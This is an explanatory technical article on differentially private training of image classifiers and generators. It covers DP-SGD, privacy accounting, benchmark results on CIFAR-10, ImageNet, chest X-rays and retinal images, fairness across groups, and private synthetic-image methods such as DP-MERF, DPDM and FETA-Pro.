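A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeats one step many times. Each step takes a random batch of pictures, calculates a small change to each parameter that would reduce the network's errors on them, and makes a fraction of that change. The changes calculated for one picture form its gradient, a list with one number per parameter. A picture that the network classifies badly usually has a large gradient.

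DP-SGD, in the form that Abadi and colleagues gave it in 2016, treats the gradients before they reach the parameters. For a collection of N pictures, each step goes as follows:

1. Pick each picture with probability B/N, which gives a batch of about B pictures.
2. Compute the gradient of every picture in the batch separately.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than C to length C, keeping its direction. This is called clipping.
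4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each number in the sum.
5. Divide the result by B, multiply it by a step size η, and subtract it from the parameters.

In symbols, with w for the parameters, gᵢ for the gradient of picture i and ξ for a list of independent standard normal numbers,

w_new = w − (η/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ) + σC·ξ).

Adding or removing one picture changes the sum by at most C, so the sensitivity is C. This holds for both a 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit and a 20-megapixel photograph, because the gradient has one number per parameter, not one per pixel. It also holds for any picture, however unusual, so this method, unlike some of the face-code methods, doesn't require an estimate of how far apart two pictures can be.

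Lowering C reduces the noise, but it also shortens more gradients, and the long ones lose much of their weight, so the average points in a somewhat wrong direction. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, conclude from earlier results that reducing the noise probably matters more. They found that values of C up to 1 worked about equally well once they rescaled the step size to match, and they used C = 1 throughout.

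### Noise in nine million directions

Suppose a network has 9 million parameters, the batch has 16,384 pictures, C = 1 and σ = 10. De and colleagues used nearly these settings for their best CIFAR-10 classifier. The noise on each number in the summed gradient has a standard deviation of 10, ten times the most that any one picture can contribute. Dividing by 16,384 reduces this to about 0.0006 per parameter. Over 9 million parameters, the noise has a length of 0.0006 × √9,000,000, or about 1.8. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, and reaches 1 only if all the gradients point the same way.

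The noise is therefore nearly twice as long as the strongest possible signal, and it gets longer as the network grows. Many researchers concluded that large networks would do badly under DP-SGD, so they worked on small networks or on ways to shrink the gradient.

Comparing the total lengths of the noise and the signal is misleading, though, because the noise spreads evenly over 9 million directions and the signal points in only one. Along that direction the noise is only about 0.0006, so a signal of length 0.01 is 16 times as strong. The rest of the noise moves the parameters at right angles to the signal, which probably has little effect on most of the network's answers. Noise also partly cancels from step to step, while a steady signal adds up. Over 2,000 steps, a steady signal of 0.001 adds up to 2, and the noise in the same direction to about 0.03.

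Results on CIFAR-10 fit this account. At ε = 8, a 40-layer network reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for a 16-layer network trained with smaller batches. At ε = 1, the two were nearly level, with 56.4% for the 40-layer network and 56.8% for the 16-layer one.

### Counting the steps

Every training step reveals a little about the pictures in its batch, so ε grows during training. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough rule that ε is about B√T/(σN) after T steps, where B is the batch size, σ the noise multiplier and N the number of training images. Quadrupling the steps doubles ε, and doubling the number of images halves it. The rule is a good guide to these proportions but not to the value of ε. For De and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 run, it gives 1.6, while the proper calculation gives 8, mainly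 because the rule leaves out δ.

A program called a privacy accountant does the proper calculation, taking σ, the sampling rate B/N and T and returning an upper bound on ε. This bound is much tighter than the one from basic composition, which adds up a separate guarantee for each step. For the hospital's 2,000 steps, basic composition would give an ε of around 500, even after accounting for the random sampling.

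Private training can run for only a limited number of steps. For a fixed ε and batch size, more noise per step allows more steps. With batches of 4,096 at ε = 8, De and colleagues got the best accuracy with a σ of about 3 and some 2,500 steps. Accuracy was lower with less noise and fewer steps, or with more of both. Ordinary training has no such limit, and more steps nearly always improve the fit to the training pictures.

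The table shows the settings and results for the 40-layer network on CIFAR-10, with batches of 16,384 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noise column gives the standard deviation per parameter after averaging.

| ε | σ | Steps | Noise per parameter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 906 | 0.0024 | 56.4% |
| 2 | 24 | 1,156 | 0.0015 | 65.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 1,765 | 0.0010 | 73.5% |
| 8 | 9.4 | 2,000 | 0.0006 | 81.4% |
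| No privacy | 0 | no limit | 0 | over 95% |

A stricter guarantee costs twice over, because each step is noisier and there are fewer of them.

### Recovering some of the accuracy

De and colleagues started with a standard network that reached only 50.8% accuracy at ε = 8, then changed one part of the training at a time. They measured accuracy on 5,000 images held out from the training set.

| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy |
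|---|---|
| No normalisation, batches of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardisation (rescaling the network's filters) | 71.2% |
| 16 altered copies of each picture | 78.4% |
| Averaging the parameters over the steps | 79.7% |

The starting network had no normalisation because the usual kind, batch normalisation, breaks the privacy guarantee. It rescales each picture's intermediate values using their average and spread over the whole batch, so one picture affects the gradients of all the others. Removing that picture may change all 16,384 clipped gradients by up to 2C each, and noise scaled to C cannot hide such a difference. Group normalisation does a similar rescaling with values from one picture only, so each picture's gradient stays independent of the others. Group normalisation accounts for more than half of the total improvement.

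Larger batches help because more pictures share the same noise. But they also raise the chance that any given picture takes part in a step, so σ has to rise, which reduces the gain. In De and colleagues' settings for ε = 1, going from 4,096 to 16,384 pictures meant raising σ from 10 to 40, which left the noise per parameter unchanged. For ε = 8, σ only had to rise from 3 to 9.4, and the noise per parameter fell by about a fifth. Small batches do worst because the privacy loss of a step climbs steeply once σ falls much below 1, so σ cannot shrink in proportion to the batch.

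Randomly cropping or flipping each picture is a standard way to get more out of a small dataset, because the network learns to ignore such changes. In private training, using one altered copy per picture lowered accuracy, apparently because it makes the gradients more erratic. Clipping the gradients of 16 copies separately would let one picture contribute up to 16C to the sum, and the noise would have to grow to match. De and colleagues instead average the gradients of a picture's copies and then clip the average. The picture still contributes at most C, so the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee, and the average is steadier than any single gradient.

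Averaging the parameters over the training steps also adds no privacy loss. The accountant's bound already holds against an attacker who sees the network after every step, so averaging those versions is post-processing.

Private training takes a lot of computing time. For the 81.4% result, training took about 655 passes through the 50,000 pictures with 32 altered copies of each, or roughly 21,000 gradients per picture. Each step is also slower, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each picture and ordinary training does not. On one of Google's AI chips, a DP-SGD step for a common 50-layer network took about nine times as long as an ordinary step. De and colleagues suggest batches of about 2,048 for people with limited computing power who train a similar network on CIFAR-10. They also chose their settings through many trial runs on the same data and did not count those runs towards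 ε.

### Accuracy without public pictures

In 2022, De and colleagues reported 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a large advance on the previous best of 71.7% at ε = 7.5. Klause and colleagues soon combined the same techniques with one of their own and reached 82.5%. Even so, the private classifier gets nearly one picture in five wrong, while an ordinary one gets fewer than one in twenty wrong.

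At small ε, simpler methods did better. Tramèr and Boneh had already reached 60.3% at ε = 1 by using hand-designed filters and training only a small model on top with DP-SGD. Their approach needs few training steps, but its accuracy is limited, since the same model reaches only 71% without privacy. According to Mokhtari and colleagues, Tang and colleagues later beat both results by first training the network on images generated by random processes, which contain nobody's data.

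ImageNet is much harder, with 1,000 categories and about 1,270 training images in each. De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 with a 50-layer network, up from 6.9% at ε = 13.2 in earlier work. A standard network of the same depth gets about 77% without privacy. The private training took 71,589 steps, or about 920 passes through the dataset. In 2023, Sander and colleagues raised the private accuracy to 39.2%.

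The ImageNet record then did not improve for at least two years. In November 2025, *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) still cited 39.2% as the best result, and its own method reached 38.1%. The method adapts Adam, the optimiser used in most ordinary training, to private training. Adam gives each parameter its own step size, based on how large its past gradients were. The noise in DP-SGD makes those sizes look alike across parameters, which removes Adam's advantage. DP-MicroAdam uses only the largest 1% or so of the numbers in each noisy gradient and carries the rest over to later steps, where weak but steady signals can build up while noise tends to cancel. This happens after the noise is added, so it uses no extra privacy budget.

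DP-MicroAdam's advantage over DP-SGD is small when both use the same set-up. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, Hudişteanu and colleagues got 71.4% with DP-MicroAdam and 71.0% with DP-SGD, and at ε = 2 DP-SGD was ahead by 52.4% to 50.5%. De and colleagues had reached 79.5% with the same type of network, so the training recipe matters far more here than the optimiser. DP-MicroAdam's main benefit may be that it needs less computation. Its ImageNet run took 8 graphics processors 8.5 days, or 68 processor-days, while the 32.4% run that Hudişteanu and colleagues list for comparison took 128 processor-days. It also needed little tuning.

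Comparing such records is difficult because papers use different values of ε, different accountants and different public data. Mokhtari and colleagues keep a public leaderboard that lists all three for each result. They mark every entry as unverified until someone else reproduces it and checks the privacy proof. The list depends on submissions and is incomplete. It still ranks De and colleagues' 2022 results first for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without public data, although better results exist.

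### The difference a public start makes

Most of the accuracy loss on everyday photographs disappears if DP-SGD only adjusts a network already trained on other pictures. De and colleagues trained a network without privacy on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of 4 billion labelled pictures, then used DP-SGD to train only its last layer on ImageNet.

| ε | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.6% |
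| 0.5 | 83.8% |
| 1 | 84.4% |
| 8 | 86.7% |
| No privacy | 88.5% |

At ε = 0.1, this network is as accurate as the standard 50-layer network trained without privacy. Training it at ε = 8 instead of without privacy lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with about 45 points for the 50-layer network trained from scratch. The program can compute the frozen layers' output once and store it, which made it practical to use batches of 262,144 images, a fifth of the dataset. Berrada and colleagues later used a network nearly four times as large and reached 86.8% accuracy at ε = 1 and 88.5% at ε = 8, against 89.9% without privacy.

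Pretraining on ImageNet without privacy also improves accuracy on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1, a pretrained network reached 94.7%, compared with 56.8% for De and colleagues' best network trained from scratch. These guarantees cover only the private images, and researchers disagree about which images may count as public.

### X-rays and retinas

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 consist of photographs of everyday things, as do the public collections used to pretrain networks. Photographs of things like frogs rarely need privacy protection, so Mokhtari and colleagues built a benchmark on two medical collections, CheXpert and EyePACS. The CheXpert task is to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. EyePACS has 35,126 training and 53,576 test photographs of retinas, each graded from 0 (no diabetic eye disease) to 4 (severe).

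The benchmark fixes ε at 1, 3, 5 and 8 and groups results by the public data used: none, ImageNet, the two billion captioned web images of LAION-2B, or any public data. It also has researchers report the scores of models that never trained on the private images, which amounts to ε = 0. Without these scores, readers might not know that an off-the-shelf model already beats a new record for private training.

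Mokhtari and colleagues then tested several networks themselves, training each for 20 passes through the data in batches of 1,024. The scores are AUC values, as in the X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

| Collection and model | Public data | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, hand-designed filters | none | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
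| CheXpert, Wide-ResNet | none | 76.9 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| CheXpert, Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | 78.5 | 79.4 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| CheXpert, CLIP model | LAION-2B | 80.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| EyePACS, hand-designed filters | none | 63.7 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| EyePACS, Wide-ResNet | none | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| EyePACS, Wide-ResNet | ImageNet | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| EyePACS, CLIP model | LAION-2B | 65.5 | 70.3 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

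De and colleagues used a type of network called Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. CLIP is a large network trained on web images and their captions. Here it stays fixed while DP-SGD trains a small network on its output.

In this table, the drop in score under privacy depends on how much of the model DP-SGD trains. The CLIP model loses less than two points on CheXpert between no privacy and ε = 1, but never scores above 82.3. The pre-trained Wide-ResNet, with all its layers trainable, loses nine points at ε = 1 but has a higher best score. On EyePACS, the Wide-ResNet without public data is barely better than guessing at any ε.

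On EyePACS, Mokhtari and colleagues list 95.1 as the best non-private score, against 80.8 for their best private model at ε = 8. The same network scores 83.6 without noise, so about 11 points of the 14-point gap come from the choice of network and training recipe rather than from privacy.

The CLIP model leads on CheXpert at ε = 1 and ε = 3, but the pre-trained Wide-ResNet leads on EyePACS at every ε. Results on CIFAR-10 would not have suggested this, because a CLIP-based model gets about 94.6% there at ε = 3 with hardly any training. (The paper's text reports 99.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for such a model before any training, but that figure is almost certainly an AUC, since the tables list it next to figures of about 94.6.) Without training, the larger CLIP model scores 59.1 on CheXpert and 50.7 on EyePACS, which is no better than chance.

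Mokhtari and colleagues also tried De and colleagues' techniques one after another at ε = 3. Normalisation helped nearly everywhere. The remaining techniques had added 13 points on CIFAR-10, from 66.3% to 79.7%, but for a small network on hand-designed filters they added about one point on CheXpert and 0.3 on EyePACS. Larger batches helped in 80% of the CheXpert tests and did not help on EyePACS. Altered copies of images generally helped on CheXpert but hurt on EyePACS, and parameter averaging helped only occasionally. Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not transfer to medical images.

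That conclusion is probably a little too strong. Mokhtari and colleagues kept the number of passes at 20, so making batches four times as large cut the number of steps to a quarter, and De and colleagues had found that large batches need more passes. When Mokhtari and colleagues allowed more passes on EyePACS, larger batches helped the hand-designed filters there too. They also used at most 8 altered copies because they lacked computing power, and most of the models in this test had few layers to train. The experiments show that the techniques do not work automatically, but a hospital that tuned them to its own pictures might gain more.

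Berrada and colleagues offer evidence for this on CheXpert. They pretrained a network on 14 million public images from a larger version of ImageNet, then trained it privately with a similar recipe: no batch normalisation, very large batches, a carefully tuned σ and parameter averaging. It reached an AUC of 86.3 at ε = 1 and 89.2 at ε = 8, higher than any private score in the table. The same network scored 90.0 without privacy, so privacy lowered the AUC by less than one point at ε = 8. On MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection of 377,000 chest X-rays, the scores were 76.4 at ε = 1, 79.5 at ε = 8 and 81.1 without privacy. The best non-private systems, which are more complex, score about 93 on CheXpert and 84 on MIMIC-CXR.

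The accuracy loss of less than one point is small, but ε = 8 is a weak guarantee. Berrada and colleagues show that the guarantee is stronger for DP-SGD than the general definition suggests. With 18 or more equally likely candidates, an attacker trying to find out which one was in the training data can be right at most half the time. The general bound for ε = 8 gives the same assurance only with nearly 3,000 candidates. These figures apply when each person has one picture in the collection. A CheXpert patient with four X-rays has much less protection, so the results at ε = 1 are more relevant for that patient.

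### Who bears the loss

An average score can hide large differences between groups of people. Suppose five of 50,000 training pictures show a rare condition, and the hospital trains with the settings from the example above. A batch of 16,384 contains one or two of the five. Together they can move the average gradient by at most about 0.0001, against noise of 0.0006 in the same direction, so their signal takes nearly 40 steps to match the noise. A group of 500 pictures can move the average 100 times as far, enough to stand out from the noise at every step. Clipping may widen the gap, because the network tends to do worse on unusual pictures, so their gradients are longer and get cut more.

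Some of the accuracy loss is inherent in the guarantee. Private training has to produce almost the same model if any one picture is missing, so the model cannot learn something that only one picture shows.

De and colleagues cite four studies published between 2019 and 2021, the first by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, as showing that private training can lower accuracy on under-represented groups. Medical classifiers trained without privacy can also perform unevenly. Berrada and colleagues point to earlier work in which such classifiers missed disease on X-rays more often in underserved groups, defined by race, age, sex or type of insurance. The noise added in private training could make this disparity worse.

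In 2023, Berrada and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argued that private training doesn't have to treat groups of people unequally. They divided the MIMIC-CXR patients into groups by combinations of age, sex and race. They measured how far each group's AUC fell below the AUC for all patients, both with the private network at ε = 8 and with the ordinary one, and averaged the results over 20 training runs. The difference between the two networks' shortfalls varied more in small groups, but on average it was close to zero for groups of every size. They report the same pattern on CheXpert, at smaller ε, and for networks that they trained from scratch on the smaller collections used in earlier studies. They suspect that earlier private models treated groups unequally because those models were inaccurate.

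The two sets of findings are compatible. The MIMIC-CXR groups come from 377,000 X-rays, and a network pretrained on public images already has most of the general skills it needs, so even a modest group may provide enough signal, though five pictures of a rare condition would not. Berrada and colleagues say that a group may need some minimum size, and that they only examined the demographic groups already recorded in these collections. Their result also concerns only the extra harm from privacy, so a private network that matches an ordinary one still has the ordinary one's shortfalls.

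They advise anyone who trains a private classifier to check for unequal results on their own data. Publishing those results is difficult for small groups. In a group of 20 test patients, a change in one patient's result moves the accuracy by five percentage points, so publishing the exact figure could reveal something about that patient. If a hospital adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 to the number of correct answers, the published accuracy will be off by about five points on average. The hospital can therefore report accuracy least precisely for small groups, which are also the groups that private training is most likely to harm.

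## How can synthetic images be generated from private pictures alone?

A private classifier does only one task. A hospital that doesn't know what others will want to study could instead build a generator, a program that makes new pictures resembling the private ones. The hospital uses its whole privacy budget to build the generator directly, or to make a noisy summary of the pictures and build the generator from that. It can then publish any number of synthetic pictures without further privacy loss, under the post-processing rule.

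Many private generators start from a model trained on public pictures. Li, Gong and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Easy to Hard* that the benefit depends partly on how similar the public and private pictures are, and for some medical scans there may be no similar public collection. Other methods learn from the private pictures alone.

These methods use either a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a diffusion model. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture in one step, and the discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Training rewards the generator for pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, generates a picture by removing noise step by step. Its training adds noise to real pictures and adjusts a network to recover the originals. This noise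 gives no formal privacy because training also uses the clean pictures, and Carlini and colleagues showed that ordinary diffusion models can reproduce some of them. The noise that protects privacy has to be added separately.

Researchers usually measure the quality of generated pictures with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network turns each real and each generated picture into a list of features. FID compares the average and the spread of the features in the two sets, and it is 0 when they match. Because the network learned its features from everyday photographs, FID may miss details that matter in an X-ray.

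### A single noisy summary

*DP-MERF* (Harder, Adamczewski and Park, 2020) reduces the private collection to one list of averages, adds noise to that list once, and then trains a generator until the generator's pictures have nearly the same averages.

The quantities they average are called random features. To compute them, a program draws D/2 lists of random numbers, ω₁, ω₂ and so on, each as long as the picture's list of pixel values x. It multiplies each list with the picture, number by number, adds up the products to get ω·x, and takes the cosine and the sine:

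φ(x) = √(2/D) · (cos(ω₁·x), …, cos(ω_{D/2}·x), sin(ω₁·x), …, sin(ω_{D/2}·x)).

The squares of a number's cosine and sine add up to 1, so φ(x) has length 1 for every possible picture. The method therefore needs no clipping. For N pictures, the published summary is

μ = (1/N) · (φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_N)) + Gaussian noise.

Replacing one picture changes the average by at most 2/N, which is the sensitivity. Under the add-or-remove convention, it is about 1/N.

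With N = 50,000, the sensitivity under replacement is 0.00004. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the Gaussian rule multiplies this by 4.85, so the noise on each feature has a standard deviation of about 0.0002. Harder and colleagues use around 10,000 features, so each feature of a single picture lies between −0.014 and 0.014. Over all 10,000 features, the noise vector has a length of about 0.02, while the true average vector has a length of at most 1. At ε = 0.2, the noise vector is five times as long, or about 0.1.

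To make labelled pictures, the method keeps a separate list of features for each category. Each picture adds to only one list, so the noise on each number stays the same, but the signal in each list is weaker. A category with a tenth of the pictures has a signal of length at most 0.1, the same as the noise at ε = 0.2. A rare condition with 500 pictures has a signal of at most 0.01, half the noise even at ε = 1. Harder and colleagues use noisy counts of the pictures in each category to scale up the lists for rare ones, so that the generator still learns to produce them, but this enlarges the noise as much as the signal.

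At each training step, the generator makes a batch of pictures, and a program computes their average features and adjusts the generator to bring these closer to the noisy summary. Training can run for any number of steps, with a network of any size, without weakening the privacy guarantee, because it no longer uses the private pictures. The network can also use batch normalisation, which DP-SGD rules out. In *From Easy to Hard++* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), this stage took about a minute on CIFAR-10.

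Harder and colleagues then trained 12 kinds of classifier on the generated pictures and tested them on real ones. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The table shows the classifiers' average accuracy.

| Collection | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | No noise | Trained on real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 61.0% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 87.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 52.6% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 78.0% |

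Decision trees and similar classifiers lower the averages because they overfit the generated pictures. A small neural network trained on the generated digits reached 76.8% at ε = 0.2 and 80.7% at ε = 1, compared with 97.8% when trained on real digits.

Removing the noise gives no improvement over ε = 1, so the remaining gap of about 20 points must come from the summary, the generator or the way it was fitted. Harder and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in the distance that the generator is trained to reduce. In the example with 50,000 pictures at ε = 1, the noise contributes at most 0.08 to this error, and using only 10,000 random features contributes at most 0.20. At ε = 0.2, the noise contributes up to 0.40. Using more features would reduce the 0.20 bound but add noise to more numbers.

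### How much a summary can match

*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching* (Ding, He and Zhu, October 2026) analyses a general scheme that resembles DP-MERF. A moment is the average of a function over all the records, such as the average of one random feature. The scheme privately estimates the chosen moments, then searches for the probability distribution, over a fixed public list of candidate records, whose moments are closest to the estimates. It draws the synthetic records from that distribution.

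The search also corrects some of the noise. Suppose each record is one number, and the noisy estimates are 0.5 for the average and 0.2 for the average of the squares. No dataset has these values, because the average of the squares can't be less than the square of the average, which is 0.25. The scheme replaces the estimates with the nearest possible pair. If "nearest" is measured by straight-line distance, this never moves the estimates further from the truth. DP-MERF's generator makes a similar correction because it can only match averages that actual pictures could have, but its training isn't guaranteed to find the closest match.

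Ding and colleagues also include the error from publishing a finite number of records, which is at most about 1/√m for m records. For 60,000 pictures this limit is about 0.004, much less than the likely error from noise. Publishing millions more does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it only brings the published set closer to the generator's output, not to the private pictures.

The error from noise depends on what the synthetic data should preserve. DP-MERF uses a Gaussian kernel, which compares datasets only through averages of very smooth functions. Ding and colleagues show that the error for this kernel falls in proportion to 1/(Nε), so doubling the collection halves it. For the Laplace kernel, which allows less smooth functions, the error for records with many values falls roughly as 1/√(Nε), so doubling the collection cuts it by about 29%. They also prove that no private method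 can do much better in either case.

The strictest requirement is to preserve the average of every function whose value changes no faster than the picture does. The best error rate cited for this is (Nε)^(−1/d), where d is the number of values in a record. An MNIST digit has 784 values, so doubling the collection would reduce the error by less than 0.1%. The rates hold for a fixed d and leave out factors that may grow with d, so they are a rough guide for pictures at best. Still, they suggest that a summary can remain useful despite strong noise because it preserves only some smooth properties of the collection.

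The scheme is impractical for pictures because the list of candidates would be too long. A 784-pixel grid with only two brightness levels per pixel has 2^784 possible pictures, or about 10^236, which is why DP-MERF needs a neural network to search for pictures. Ding and colleagues also cite a proof, based on a standard assumption in cryptography, that no reasonably fast private algorithm can preserve the relationships between all pairs of yes/no values for every possible dataset. This result applies to black-and-white pictures, which are lists of yes/no values. But it concerns the worst possible dataset, and real photographs are much more regular because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

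### Noise in the training of a GAN

A generator can also learn from the private pictures directly, with noise added during training. In a GAN, only the discriminator is trained on the private pictures, so DP-GAN, proposed in 2018, uses DP-SGD only for the discriminator. The generator learns from the discriminator's scores for generated pictures, which makes its training post-processing. In the version Gong and colleagues tested, DP-SGD added noise to the gradients for the discriminator's 1.8 million parameters but not for the generator's 3.8 million.

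*GS-WGAN* (Chen, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) adds the noise later. The generator's gradient is the product of two parts: how the discriminator's score changes with each pixel of the generated picture, and how each pixel changes with the generator's parameters. Only the first part depends on private pictures, so only it needs noise.

The score part of the gradient has one value per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit. The noise's length grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is about 70 times shorter than noise of the same strength on 3.8 million parameters. The method's loss function also keeps this part of the gradient close to a known length, so it needs little clipping. Chen and colleagues report that this more precise use of noise allows deeper generators.

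GS-WGAN trains several discriminators, each on a separate part of the private collection, so each picture influences only one of them. The discriminators train on the private pictures without added noise, so the owner can publish the generator but must keep the discriminators secret, whereas DP-GAN allows the owner to publish both.

GANs are hard to train even without privacy. They often suffer from mode collapse, where the generator makes only a few kinds of picture. Harder and colleagues trained a private GAN on artificial data made up of 25 clusters of points. Without noise, it reproduced the data almost perfectly, but at ε = 1 it missed some clusters. Gong and colleagues tested DP-GAN on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 and found that 67% of the generated pictures lay close to a real one, but only 1% of the real pictures had a generated one nearby. Such pictures would give a classifier very little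 of the real collection's variety to train on.

### Noise in the training of a diffusion model

Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, were the first to train diffusion models with DP-SGD, and they call their method DPDM. They give three reasons why diffusion models should tolerate the noise better than GANs:

- The network has a simple goal, recovering a clean picture from a noisy one, and no opponent to train against.
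- Each of the many small denoising steps is easier to learn than making a whole picture at once. On artificial data with two values per record, Dockhorn and colleagues found that the denoising network was much less complex than a GAN's generator.
- Adding a little fresh random noise while generating a picture can correct earlier errors, which helps when the network is inaccurate.

"Differentially Private Diffusion Models" changes DP-SGD mainly by adding a technique called noise multiplicity. In ordinary training, a program takes a picture, adds noise at one randomly chosen level, and measures how well the network recovers the original. The result depends heavily on the noise level, so one measurement is a poor guide to improving the network. Ordinary training makes up for this by taking very many steps, but each step of private training uses some of the privacy budget.

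DPDM therefore uses each picture at K noise levels in the same step and averages the results:

loss(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ λ(sₖ) · ‖D(x + nₖ, sₖ) − x‖².

Here sₖ is the k-th noise level, nₖ is noise of that strength, D is the denoising network, and λ sets how much each level counts. For each picture, the program computes one gradient from the average loss and clips it once to length at most C. One picture therefore contributes at most C to the sum, so the extra noise levels do not weaken the privacy guarantee. De and colleagues treat altered copies of a picture in the same way.

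Dockhorn and colleagues prove that the variance of the loss falls as 1/K, so 32 noise levels reduce its random error by a factor of nearly six. *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025) reports that the benefit levels off around K = 32, probably because a larger K does not reduce the randomness that comes from the choice of pictures in the batch and from the privacy noise. Computing time keeps growing with K. DPDM also averages the network's parameters over the training steps and uses large batches (4,096 pictures for MNIST). Gong and colleagues needed 20.5 hours to train DPDM on CIFAR-10 using a server with four graphics processors, compared with about a minute for DP-MERF's generator.

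### Why a larger budget helps some methods more

DP-MERF works fairly well at ε = 0.2 but hardly improves above ε = 1. Gradient methods work poorly at small ε but improve much more as it increases. Harder and colleagues found that the GAN methods of the time did not produce usable pictures at ε of 1 or below. When Gong and colleagues raised ε from 1 to 10, the FID of DPDM, a gradient method, fell from 36.1 to 4.4 on MNIST and from 153.9 to 28.8 on CelebA. DP-MERF's FID fell only from 113.7 to 106.3 on MNIST, and it rose from 66.3 to 106.4 on Fashion-MNIST.

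The difference comes from how the methods use their privacy budgets. DP-MERF uses its whole budget to measure the average features once. Under the add-or-remove convention, with 50,000 pictures and ε = 1, the noise on each number in that average is about 0.0001 times the maximum length of one picture's feature vector. DP-SGD spreads its budget over a new measurement at every step. Gong and colleagues train on MNIST at ε = 1 for about 2,000 steps, with batches of 4,096 and noise about 15 times the clipping length. After averaging over the batch, the noise on each number is about 0.004 times the clipping length, so the relative noise is roughly 40 times that of DP-MERF.

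If all 2,000 steps measured the same quantity, the noise would average out to about 0.0001, the same as for the summary. But the gradient changes as the network learns, and each step depends on the earlier ones. At a small ε, the early steps are so noisy that the network may never learn to produce more than rough shapes.

At a larger ε, DP-SGD can keep learning from textures and small details after the network has learned the outlines, because its gradients come from the full pictures. A summary contains only the averages its designer chose, so measuring them more accurately doesn't add detail. Richer features would capture more detail, but if there are more of them, noise must be added to more numbers.

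### Starting with averages

Li and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called DP-FETA. They spend a little of the budget on noisy average pictures, train a diffusion model on these, and then continue with DP-SGD on the private pictures. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a model learns easy material before hard material. To make one average picture, a program:

1. picks a random group of private pictures;
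2. shortens any picture whose list of pixel values is longer than a maximum length C;
3. averages the group and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/B, where B is the expected group size.

For a digit of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the maximum length is √784 = 28, so C = 28 leaves every picture unchanged. With a group of 6,000 digits and σ = 20, the noise on each pixel is about 0.09, roughly a tenth of the range from black to white. The program repeats this to get a small set of noisy averages. The diffusion model can train on them for as long as the owner likes, because post-processing does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

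Li and colleagues also tried using the most common brightness at each pixel. The program counts how many pictures fall into each brightness range at that pixel, adds noise to the counts and picks the range with the highest noisy count. One picture adds 1 to a single count at each of the 784 pixels, so the ℓ2 sensitivity of all the counts together is √784 = 28.

The averages show rough outlines and colours, so DP-SGD starts from a network that can already produce these. Li and colleagues report that, on average over four datasets, DP-FETA improves FID by 33.1% and the accuracy of classifiers trained on the synthetic images by 2.1% compared with DPDM, which has no such warm-up. DP-FETA usually worked best with far fewer average images than private ones.

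Averages work best when pictures line up, as centred digits and faces do. An average of many dogs in different poses shows little more than a blur. In January 2026, Gong and colleagues introduced FETA-Pro, which adds a step between the averages and DP-SGD:

1. Train the diffusion model on the noisy average pictures, 50 of them for MNIST and 500 for CelebA.
2. Measure the average of 10,000 random features with noise, as DP-MERF does, and train a small GAN-type generator to match it. Make 60,000 pictures with this generator and train the diffusion model on them.
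3. Train the diffusion model on the private pictures with DP-SGD.

Gong and colleagues call the random features "frequency features" because the cosines and sines respond to wave-like patterns in a picture. Pictures made from them show more edges and texture than the averages do. On a measure of how varied the pixel values are, CIFAR-10 pictures made from averages scored 0.52, those made from frequency features 1.06 and the originals 1.24, so the steps run from simple to complex.

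FETA-Pro needs the extra generator because a diffusion model makes a picture over many steps, while the noisy features describe only finished pictures. When Gong and colleagues trained the diffusion model to match the features directly, the FID on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 was 238, compared with 120 for FETA-Pro. Using a second diffusion model as the extra generator gave an FID of 231.

They also tested which parts of the warm-up matter. The table shows FID at ε = 1, with the same total budget in every row. Camelyon is a collection of small tissue images, some containing tumour cells.

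| Warm-up before DP-SGD | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CelebA | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPDM) | 36.1 | 28.8 or 53.5 | 153.9 | 111.9 |
| Averages only (DP-FETA) | 13.7 | 31.4 | 60.2 | 52.8 |
| Frequency features only | 9.8 | 31.1 | 58.0 | 45.2 |
| Averages, then frequency features | 8.0 | 27.8 | 48.0 | 31.0 |

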